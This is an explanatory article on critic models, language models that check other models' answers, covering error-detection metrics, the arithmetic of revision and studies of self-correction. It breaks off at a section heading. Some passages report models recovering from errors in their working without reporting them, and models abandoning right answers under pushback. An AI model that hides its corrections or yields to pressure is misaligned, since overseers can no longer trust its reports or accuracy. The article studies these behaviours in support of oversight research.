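# Critic models: how one AI model is chosen to check another's answers, and whether its critique makes them more accurate

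## What a critic model does

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer, then writes a report on what is wrong with the answer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and few users check every line. Developers have therefore begun to use a second model, or the same model on a second pass, for some of the checking.

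Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and who owns it. The draft answer reads: "The Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. It opened to shipping in 1859. Egypt nationalised it in 1956 and still owns it." A critic might write: "The second sentence gives the wrong year. Work started in 1859, but the canal opened in November 1869." The draft then goes back with this note, and the user receives the same answer with the year corrected to 1869.

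The model that wrote the draft is the answering model (papers also use generator, solver or actor). The critic's note on the draft is the critique. Every critique includes a verdict, the judgement that an answer or a claim is right or wrong. If the critic returned only the verdict "incorrect", nobody would know which sentence to change. The reviser is whoever rewrites the draft, usually the answering model, though it can be the critic or a person.

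Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to answer questions, critique answers and revise them. The answering model takes a question (Q) and produces an answer (A), the critic takes Q and A and produces a critique (C), and the reviser takes Q, A and C and produces a new answer. They also trained their models to revise from Q and A alone, which serves as a control because if those revisions are just as good, the critique added nothing. On the critique task, the model had to produce a criticism even when the answer was perfect, so a separate yes-or-no score had to indicate whether the answer had any flaw worth asking about. Without a way to report that an answer has no flaws, a critic given a correct answer can only invent one, and reporting an error in a correct answer is a false alarm.

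Real systems differ in what else they show the critic. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a reviewer in the company's command-line coding tool that can read the whole codebase but cannot edit files. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system that deliberately withholds the source documents from its critic, so the critic must judge the draft as written and cannot excuse a weak passage on the grounds that the sources support it. The Suez critic saw only the question and the draft, so it had to recall the year 1869 from its training, which makes it a memory-only critic. An evidence-using critic would have looked the date up or checked it against a supplied document. This matters a lot for factual questions, because a memory-only critic that learned the wrong year in training will approve the wrong year.

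### Four uses for a critique

The Suez critique led to a revision, which is the most familiar and most demanding use of a critique. The critique has to identify the faulty sentence, and it helps if it also supplies the right correction. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) treats a critique as an intervention and grades it on whether it targets the most important problems, covers the main weaknesses, and describes the draft accurately. A critique that invents problems or misreads the draft gets a low grade.

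A system can also discard the draft and have the answering model try again. Models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt may well get the year right. This method needs only the critic's verdict, not its explanation. Some systems combine the two approaches. The critic in *Artificial Organisations* scores a draft from 0 to 100 for its chance of acceptance at a reputable journal, and any draft below a threshold, typically 85, goes back to the drafting model with comments on its weaknesses.

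The critique can also go to a person. A reader who sees the date "1859" flagged can look it up, ignore the flag, or ask for another answer. Saunders and colleagues intended critiques to be used this way.

The last use changes the model without changing the current answer. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a reviewer reads each step of a customer-service agent after the agent has taken it, and cannot block or undo it. The reviewer records whether the step was a mistake and, if so, writes one sentence on what was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. These notes then serve as training material.

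If the critic raises a false alarm, a system that resamples discards a good draft, while one that revises may replace a correct date with a false one.

### Judges, reward models and debaters

Other kinds of model also assess answers, and the literature does not always distinguish between them. A judge scores an answer or ranks several. Given the Suez draft, it returns "incorrect", a score of 4 out of 10, or a preference for another draft. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, and training adjusts the answering model to produce answers that score higher. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used both in *Constitutional AI*. They had one model act as a judge by choosing between two responses according to a written principle. They then trained a second model on those choices to score any response, and used that score as the reward.

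Unlike a critic, a debater has its own answer to defend. Two debaters on the Suez question might argue for 1859 and 1869, either in front of a judge or until one gives way. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) draws a similar line between systems in which several models debate answers and systems in which a model scores or ranks them. A critic can reasonably report that it found no error, which would be a strange thing for a debater to conclude about its opponent.

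These definitions are harder to apply to a judge that writes out its reasons before it decides. Such judges are now common. For example, the reward models in *EnGRICH* (2026) write a critique and then choose A or B. A model like this is a judge if the system keeps only its choice, and a critic if the system passes its reasons to a reviser. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) tested judges as critics by having models revise their answers to open-ended tasks using a judge's written analysis. Every answering model improved with CompassJudger-2's analyses, while analyses from a weaker judge often made the answers worse.

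Verdict accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a critic, because a model can pick the better response for bad reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke human experts' explanations into separate reasons and measured how many of them each of 19 models recovered. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini picked the better response about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% less of the human reasoning. In one case, the user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for something named "Tips", and both models agreed with the experts on which response was better. o3 pointed out that the other response broke the length limit and left out the name. o3-mini matched none of the experts' four reasons; it praised the emoji and gave credit for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. Across all cases,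 even the best models recovered only around 40% of the experts' reasons.

In the canal example, a judge could mark the draft "incorrect" because it seemed too short and still score full marks for accuracy. A reviser who relied on that reason would write a longer answer that still included 1859.

The other awkward case is a model that rereads its own draft while it is still reasoning. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often reach an answer and then keep checking it, which looks like criticism. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this checking changes the answer, using eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the passages after a first answer merely confirmed it, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. The extra checking took up between 17% and 48%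 of the text the models generated and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the formatting. Both studies tested models from 2025, and the first covered only mathematics, so they are weak evidence about how today's models check dates.

Rereading of this kind falls outside the definition of a critic used here, because the model never reads a finished answer and produces no report that anyone else could use. If a developer opens a new session and gives the same model only the question and the draft, with an instruction to list the errors, that self-critique does count. The distinction may make little difference to accuracy, though. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had the model that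 wrote them review them. On a measure that combines how many real errors the reviewer found with how many of its reports were real, a fresh session scored 28.6% and a review in the original session 27.1%, a gap well within chance. What the instruction asks for may matter more. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* describes 62 cases where DeepSeek-R1 or another model, QwQ, had failed to correct a wrong answer. When stopped after the first wrong answer and explicitly prompted to look for causes, consider alternatives and change strategy, the models corrected some of these failures.

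### Hallucination, and two meanings of "factual"

The false opening date is what people call a hallucination. *Microsoft unveils AI upgrades, rolls out Copilot Cowork to early-access customers*, a Reuters report (Sophia, 2026), defines hallucinations as cases "where systems generate false information". Factuality is the extent to which the claims in an answer are correct. "Correct" has two meanings here, and an answer can be correct in only one of them.

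One meaning is truth about the world. The canal opened in 1869, even if a document gives a different date. The other meaning is support in the source the model was using, such as a page or report. If the user had uploaded a brochure that misprinted the date as 1859, the answer "1859" would be supported but false. If the brochure gave no date, "1869" would be true but unsupported, and a critic asked to check the answer against the brochure would be right to object to it.

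An example from Saunders and colleagues shows the second kind of checking. A model was asked to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who takes the narrator adventuring, which ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". Its answer described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer put the kingdom in Minecraft. The evidence for this correction was in the passage, although the critic did need to know that Minecraft is a game. An evaluator can check a summary like this by reading a short text, whereas the researchers note that checking facts about the world takes "a lot of effort and expertise".

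A critic may be very good at spotting claims that a document doesn't support but unable to tell whether the document is right, so results on one task don't automatically carry over to the other. Critics that use evidence usually check whether it supports a claim and treat that support as a sign that the claim is true, which is reasonable when the sources are good.

### Where the role came from

The current role of critic models developed within about a year. In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped human evaluators find more flaws in the summaries. They wanted to improve oversight, since people need help finding what is wrong with models' work as models take on harder tasks.

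In December of that year Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had a model criticise and revise its own replies without human help. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The model then criticised each reply under one of 16 written principles, such as a request to identify anything dangerous or illegal, and rewrote it. Each prompt went through four rounds of this. The revised replies became training data for a new model, so the critiques shaped its answers but were never shown to users. The method targeted harm, not factual error, but the results are also relevant to fact-checking. The researchers found that critiques from their largest model were sometimes reasonable but "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally less harmful, so a better answer doesn't prove that the critique was accurate. For large models,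 skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop in everyday use rather than in training. One model drafts an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds, with no additional training. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. Specific comments mattered a good deal on some tasks. When the model had to reverse the sentiment of a text, for example, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and zero with none.

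The gains were largest on tasks where quality is a matter of taste, such as making a chat reply more engaging. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback on its own work was that everything looked good for 94% of the problems. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points, so the model could correct some of its mistakes once something else had detected them. None of the seven tasks tested the model's factual accuracy about the world.

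By 2026 critics had become a product feature, often with one company's model reviewing another's draft. In March Microsoft announced that its research assistant would have OpenAI's GPT write a report and Anthropic's Claude review it, a feature available through its early-access programme. GitHub's coding tool also uses a critic from a different model family, because it should be less likely to share the first model's blind spots. The main model decides what to do with the critic's advice. In May GitHub (2026) extended the feature so that Claude reviews GPT's work as well as the reverse. On 1 December Pogorelec (2026) reported in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that a new tier runs eight AI reviewers on one change and merges their findings.

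A critic makes a factual answer more accurate only if it finds real errors and the answer improves once someone acts on the critique. It also has to avoid raising so many false alarms that the real errors get missed. The result may depend on whether the critic is the answering model itself, a stronger model, or one from a different company.

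## What counts as catching an error

To score a critic, researchers need claims they already know to be true or false. Suppose they have 100 claims from model-written answers, 10 of them false, and the critic flags 7 of the false claims and 9 of the 90 true ones. Its recall, the share of false claims it flags, is 70%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of true claims it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, is 7 out of 16, or 44%.

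So more than half of this critic's objections are mistaken, even though it objects to only 10% of the true claims. There are nine times as many true claims as false ones, so that 10% outnumbers the false claims it catches.

Accuracy, the share of all claims the critic classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The example critic scores 88%, while one that approved every claim would score 90%. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is low whenever either is low. The example critic has an F1 of 54%. A critic that approves everything has zero recall, so its F1 is also zero.

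### Why better answers make a critic less useful

If the same critic checks 100 claims from a better answering model, and only 2 of them are false, it will flag on average 1.4 of the false claims and 9.8 of the true ones, so about 12% of its flags will be right. In general, precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of claims that are false, r is the critic's recall and f is its false-alarm rate.

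In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Of the claims that the evidence could settle, 21% were false. The share is probably lower for a current model answering ordinary questions, because the study used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its questions make mistakes likely.

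| False claims per 100 | Real errors flagged | True claims flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 14.7 | 7.9 | 65% | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 12.5% | 21% |

The critic is the same in every row. In the last row, it raises about 11 flags to catch one or two errors, so anyone who checks them all will spend most of the time on claims that were true. To get back to 44% precision, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to under 2%. Its recall would probably fall too, because the errors a better model still makes are likely to be harder to spot. A developer who upgrades the answering model but keeps the old critic may find that checking its flags is no longer worth the time.

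Real counts from mathematics show the same effect. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to comment on each step of its own working and give a verdict on its final answer. On the MATH-500 problem set, about 12% of the model's answers were wrong. It caught 33% of those and rejected 4% of its correct answers. On the harder Minerva set, where 69% of its answers were wrong, it caught only 22% of them and rejected 10% of the correct ones. The model was a better critic on MATH-500 by both measures, but only 54% of its rejections there were right, compared with 83% on Minerva.

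Readers comparing papers should check how each one defines "F1". Xu and colleagues use it for a combination of the critic's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong answers. The example critic scores 79% on this measure in every row of the table because the formula doesn't depend on how common errors are.

### One claim or the whole answer

Many studies score critics on whole answers, where a single flag is enough to reject the answer. Niwa and colleagues found about 11 claims per answer. If the example critic's false alarms occur at random, it has a 69% chance of flagging at least one claim in an answer with 11 true claims, so it rejects most error-free answers.

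If one of the 11 claims is false, the critic rejects the answer about 90% of the time, even though its recall is 70%. The difference arises because in about 20 of every 100 such answers, the critic misses the false claim and flags only true ones. These rejections count as successes in an answer-level score, although the critic's reasons for them are wrong.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Real critics also reach right verdicts through poor criticism. *CriticBench*, a 2024 test built on reasoning problems, counted a critique as good if its verdict was right. For *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people grade the quality of critiques from that test. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but nearly a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) contained poor criticism. Another 14.6% of all critiques contained good criticism but gave the wrong verdict.

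A model choosing between two options will often be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had models pick the better of two responses and compared their critiques with human ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging. In mathematics, the models rarely reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

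In one example, the weaker response blamed the French Revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness, which the human reviewer marked as inaccurate. The model correctly chose the other response, but its critique described both as factually correct.

Locating an error is also a separate skill from suspecting one. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) made 1,001 test items by planting errors in answers from Reddit's r/AskScience forum, for example by changing "DNA" to "RNA". GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could tell whether an answer contained an error 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When an answer had a swapped term, it marked the right words in 47% of cases. When the swapped term was already marked, it restored the original only 28% of the time, although an equally good correction in different words would have counted as a failure.

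Across all the models, about 91% of the wrong locations shared no characters with the planted error. The models often picked a prominent technical term elsewhere in the answer.

False alarms can come with detailed explanations too. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a peer-review comment that faults a paper for leaving out a comparison that the paper reports. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics objected to correct programs by tracing the code wrongly and then defending the result.

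### Errors that models fix without mentioning them

A model can also recover from an error without reporting it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the working of reasoning models and let them continue. In one case the mistake carried through the rest of the working, which ended with an answer of $20. The model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

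On school-level word problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 series left an error in their working uncorrected but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43% of cases and gave the right answer without correcting it in 20%. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers wrote new problems, and the effect persisted. It also persisted when they hid the question and left the models only the corrupted working.

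When researchers measure critics, they can't treat a correct final answer as proof that the model reported the error. If the model didn't report it, a person reading the working would have no warning of it.

Silent recovery was much rarer with mistakes that the models made themselves. It occurred in under 2% of all problems, but that figure exaggerates the contrast because the models seldom made mistakes. In the word problems where their own working was wrong, the R1 models recovered roughly 7% to 11% of the time, which is still far below 55%. This is probably because the researchers planted many of their errors in problems the models could already solve, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it finds hard.

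### Where the answer key comes from

Planting errors makes a test easy to build, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. The main worry is that planted errors are too easy to catch. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on contradictions that a language model had inserted into scientific papers and on real mistakes, and every system did worse on the real ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a similar gap when they asked models to improve flawed answers without any hint about what was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of planted errors but only 70% of the problems that real users had complained about. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43% and 26%. Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed well with human judges on the planted errors but poorly on the users' complaints.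 The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, even if its direction fits the other evidence.

Some planted errors are not actually errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 92% of the changes to answers on technical and reasoning questions made the answer invalid, but only 59% of the changes to creative writing did. A critic would have lost marks for correctly approving the answers that were still valid.

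The reverse problem occurs when an answer contains an error nobody planted. The test's designers assume that everything they left alone is correct, so a critic that finds the extra error is marked as raising a false alarm. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows how often this can happen. Its AI-built answer key covered 60 cases that depended on which regulations were in force, and readers who worked through the cases reached a different outcome on 18. In one, the key listed an application as approved because it met a rule on transformer capacity, but the readers rejected it under an eligibility clause in a later regulation. The researchers dropped those 18 cases, but many of the remaining "correct" answers still left out a clause that mattered, so the measured false-alarm rate is probably too high.

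Errors that models make on their own are a fairer test, but someone has to find them first. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three people to check each one against web pages, and 29% of the claims were still labelled "not enough information". People also miss errors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined cases where GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with human labels on whether news summaries matched their articles. In 44 of these cases, both models had reported an unsupported statement in a summary that people had labelled clean, and two adjudicators agreed with the models in 43.

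That result looks somewhat inflated, because the adjudicators were two of the researchers and could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. They also accepted the models' judgment more readily when the models reported an error than when they found none. Where both models approved a summary that had been labeled as wrong, the adjudicators sided with the models in only 27 of 40 cases. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, many of the "false alarms" in the original data were probably real errors.

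Scoring a critic only against final answers can also create false alarms. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic rejected the reasoning behind 181 of 195 correct answers. All 181 rejections would count as false alarms under that scoring. Human reviewers examined eight of them and agreed each time that the reasoning was wrong. Those eight were among the rejections the critic was most confident about, so they are weak evidence about the other 173.

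### Scoring the critique itself

Some researchers compare a model's critique with one that a person wrote. *EnGRICH* describes a method that lists the key points in the human critique and labels each as matched, missing or incorrect in the model's version. If the model matches three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong, precision is three out of four, recall is three out of five, and F1 is 67%. An invented objection unrelated to the five points affects none of these scores, so high precision under this method doesn't rule out false alarms.

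Comparing a critique with a human's seems to work better than asking a model whether the critique is good. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested both methods on a small sample of 49 hand-labelled critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time when asked directly, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with those of a human critic. For GPT-5 mini, agreement rose from 49% to 86%.

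The weakness of judging critiques against a human's is that a model gets no credit for finding a real error the human missed. Some of the "flawed" critiques from Gemini and Claude may have been sound but made different points from the human's.

In *RealCritic*, Tang and colleagues judge a critique by the correction it leads to and ignore its wording. The critic reads a question and a proposed solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. Its score is the share of corrected solutions that reach the right final answer. About half of the 2,093 proposed solutions are already right, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. On average across mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 65.6% and GPT-4o scored 55.1%.

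Scoring a critique by whether the corrected answer is right comes close to measuring what a user cares about, which is whether the answer improves. But a strong model can ignore the proposed solution, solve the problem afresh and get full marks even though its critique contributed nothing. The researchers worded their instructions to discourage this and checked the output for it. A model that correctly explains why a step is wrong but can't finish the problem itself scores nothing. The test also combines two effects in a single score, which rises when the critic fixes a wrong solution and falls when it ruins a right one.

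The method also needs questions with a known answer. For open-ended writing, somebody has to judge whether the revision is better, and models don't do that reliably. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed a planted error with feedback but not without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions and preferred the fixed one only 55% of the time.

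### How much critics catch

Small models tend to accept too many wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were of this kind. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* was an extreme case early in training. Xu and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 5,000 worked solutions with comments by GPT-5. After this stage, it judged only 4% of its own answers wrong, although 27% were wrong by the researchers' figures. It caught 11% of its wrong answers and accepted 99% of its correct ones.

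They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours the ones that earn a reward. When they rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting, the share of wrong answers the model caught rose to 21%. When they added a reward for giving the right verdict on the final answer, that share reached 43%. The model's false-alarm rate, the share of good work it rejected, also rose from about 1% to about 10%.

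The counts in the paper's table put the true share of wrong answers at 28.6% after the first stage of training and 38.5% after the full training. They don't support the paper's claim that the trained model is fairly well balanced, which is based on it calling 21% of answers wrong when 29% were. The percentages in the table's column for wrong answers match the share of answers that the critic misjudged, which suggests a calculation error. Recall did improve, but the model was still approving most of its wrong answers. All these figures leave out solutions with no readable verdict, which made up almost half of the total after the first stage and about a fifth by the end.

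For factual claims and larger models, the best recent evidence comes from Niwa and colleagues. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four smaller open models to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing gets 0.31. From memory, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.60. When given the passage that settled the claim, they scored 0.77 and 0.75.

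The scores from memory are a bit unfair as a measure of the models. Nearly a third of the claims in this test were labelled "not enough information", which meant that the human checkers couldn't settle them from the web pages they had. A model can't determine that without seeing those pages. Errors made with the passage supplied are stronger evidence of poor checking, since the models only had to read it and compare it with the claim.

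The four smaller models did reasonably well when they saw a claim on its own, but much worse when they saw it inside the answer it came from, as a critic normally does. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim and the relevant passage, and 93% when also given the question and the full answer, even though its instructions were to judge only the claim. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

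All six models also did worse on the claims that mattered most, those that directly answered the question, than on supplementary details. In the Suez example, the year the canal opened is a direct answer and the seas it joins are a supplementary detail. Given the page that settled each claim, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 77% of the supplementary details but only 67% of the direct answers. GPT-5.1 scored 75% and 71%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

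## How a critique repairs or damages an answer

Recall and precision measure the critique, but the user receives the revised answer, and a revision can go wrong even after a perfect critique. The argument that critique improves answers has four premises:

1. The critic finds real errors.
2. The reviser accepts true criticism and rejects false criticism.
3. The reviser can supply the right correction.
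4. The parts of the answer that were right survive the rewrite.

Critique and revision of the Suez draft, which gave the opening year as 1859, can fail at each step. Suppose the critic misses that error and instead wrongly objects that Egypt nationalised the canal in 1952, the year of its revolution. If the reviser accepts this objection, the answer has two wrong dates instead of one.

Or suppose the critic correctly reports that 1859 is wrong but offers no replacement. The reviser then writes 1867, which is also wrong.

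The reviser might also deal with the objection by cutting the answer to "The Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, and Egypt owns it." Both claims are correct, compared with three of the four before, so a test that counts only false claims would record an improvement. But the revision doesn't say when the canal opened, which is what the user asked, and it also drops the correct date of nationalisation. Most studies of revision use questions with one short answer, so they can't detect this kind of loss.

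It is hard for a model to accept valid criticism while resisting invalid criticism. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately counts the right answers a model abandons when a user pushes back without new information and the wrong answers the model corrects after seeing relevant evidence. As its title suggests, training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at taking correction. *ReCrit* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that a model trained only with hostile feedback can learn to change its answer whenever it is criticized. The *ReCrit* method therefore mixes hostile, neutral and supportive feedback, so that the tone doesn't indicate whether the model's answer was right.

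Models often fail to correct an answer even when told it is wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models a four-option test of mathematical reasoning and told them which answers were wrong, but not why. A model that guessed among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, while GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only 17%, presumably because they often repeated the rejected answer. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Still, a critic that reports an error without a correction relies on the reviser to answer a question it has just got wrong.

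### The arithmetic of revision

Two rates determine what revision does to accuracy. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If *a* is the initial accuracy, a share 1 − *a* of the answers start out wrong, and revision repairs a fraction *r* of them. The remaining share *a* start out right, and revision breaks a fraction *h* of those. So:

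change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

At fixed recovery and harm rates, revision improves accuracy less when more answers start out right. A reviser with a recovery rate of 40% and a harm rate of 2% repairs 40% of wrong answers and breaks 2% of right ones. If 60 of 100 answers start out right, it repairs 16 of the 40 wrong ones and breaks an average of 1.2 of the 60 right ones, a gain of 14.8 points. If 95 start out right, it repairs 2 and breaks 1.9, a gain of 0.1 points.

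| Initial accuracy | Repaired per 100 answers | Broken per 100 answers | Change in accuracy | Break-even ratio *r*/*h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 1.2 | +14.8 points | 1.5 |
| 90% | 4 | 1.8 | +2.2 points | 9 |
| 95% | 2 | 1.9 | +0.1 points | 19 |
| 98% | 0.8 | 1.96 | −1.2 points | 49 |

Revision raises accuracy only if *r*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), which is shown in the last column. The reviser in the table has an *r*/*h* of 20, so it stops raising accuracy when initial accuracy reaches about 95.2%. The same base-rate problem lowers a critic's precision as answers improve. In practice, *r* and *h* would also change with a better model. Its remaining errors are harder to fix, which lowers *r*, but it may also give up fewer right answers, which would lower *h*.

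When the models tested by Tao and colleagues reviewed their own answers without any hint, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They could clearly detect errors to some degree, yet their accuracy barely changed. The break-even ratio explains why, since the models had started with 75% to 95% of answers right, which puts that ratio between 3 and 18. The questions also had four options, so a changed wrong answer often became a different wrong answer.

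Some papers use the same words for different quantities. *Return or Revise?* (2026) tests revision of answers based on retrieved documents. In one set-up, revision repaired 9.32% of drafts and corrupted 3.05%, which the paper calls the harm rate. Because both figures are shares of all drafts, the accuracy gain is the difference between them, 6.27 points, and the formula above would give the wrong result.

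### Stopping when the answer is right

Early results on self-correction overstated its benefit because the experiments never let a model revise a right answer. In several papers from 2023, a model answered a question, criticised its own answer and tried again, stopping as soon as its answer matched the answer key. This made the harm rate *h* zero, so accuracy could not fall.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this procedure with the answer key and then without it. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

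| Test and model | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised twice, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| Factual questions from memory (HotpotQA), GPT-4 | 49% | 59% | 43% |

Every gain became a loss. A user who had the answer key wouldn't need the model, and on a multiple-choice question even a random guesser improves if someone keeps rejecting its wrong answers. The factual test had only 100 questions, so GPT-4's drop there was six questions and GPT-3.5's was one. The instruction itself probably contributed to the sharp drop on commonsense questions. The wrong options often look plausible, and asking GPT-3.5 to find problems may have nudged it towards one of them.

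Huang and colleagues also found two unfair comparisons. In a constrained-writing task from *Self-Refine*, the feedback instructions spelled out requirements that the first instructions left vague. Once the first prompt included them, the initial score rose to 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. The other comparison did not match the number of attempts. In school mathematics, three copies of a model that debated for two rounds scored 83.0% using nine responses, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

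Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and reached much the same view. They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to the method, such as those where the answer breaks into parts that are easy to check separately. Correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, or when developers had trained a model for it on a large amount of data.

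The survey classifies any method that consults the correct answer as unrealistic. It also examines whether the first answer was the best the system could have produced. If a system searches the web only while revising, an improvement may just mean that it should have searched at the start. The final answer is no worse for this, but less of the improvement may be due to the critique.

### Zhang's test of 29 models

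The models in Huang and colleagues' study are now very old. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, investigated the same question using three tests and 29 open-weight models, which are released for anyone to run. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and Corr2Cause of questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

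This is a test of self-revision. Each model received the question, its own earlier answer and an instruction to check that answer, without search results, tools or a second model. Most of the instructions didn't ask for a written critique.

Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Most of the BoolQ losses were small, with 12 of the 20 under one point, but several were much larger than the biggest gain, which was 1.7 points. Phi-4-reasoning lost 9.5 points, and Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing would score about 50% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, so Devstral 2's drop may have been caused by unreadable output, which Zhang counted as wrong.

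A large net improvement can obscure the right answers that revision breaks. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. It repaired 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35%, but broke 44 of its 230 right ones, a harm rate of 19%. Revision helped because so few answers were right initially. At the same two rates, any model that started above 65% would become less accurate, and one that started at 80% would lose about 8 points.

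That starting score also seems too low. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model in the same family, began at only 35.5% on GSM8K in Zhang's runs, while the older Llama-2-70B began at 62.0% on a sample of the same problems in Huang and colleagues' study. Something in Zhang's set-up seems to have lowered the accuracy of the first answers, so part of the recovery may have come from a second chance to finish the problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a more convincing case. It began at 79.5%, corrected 48% of its errors, made 4% of its right answers wrong and gained 6.5 points.

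Zhang had 11 models revise their initial answers to BoolQ questions under five instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to change it. All five lowered accuracy on average. Accuracy fell least under the neutral instruction, which asked the model to double-check its answer but change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. The more forceful instructions to change the answer produced some extra repairs but a larger number of extra errors.

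Tao and colleagues found something similar when models revised the ratings they had inferred from film reviews. The standard instruction asked the model to agree or disagree with its earlier rating. When they instead told it to change the rating only if it could identify a specific error, it revised far less often, and its accuracy still fell, but by less.

### Revising only some of the answers

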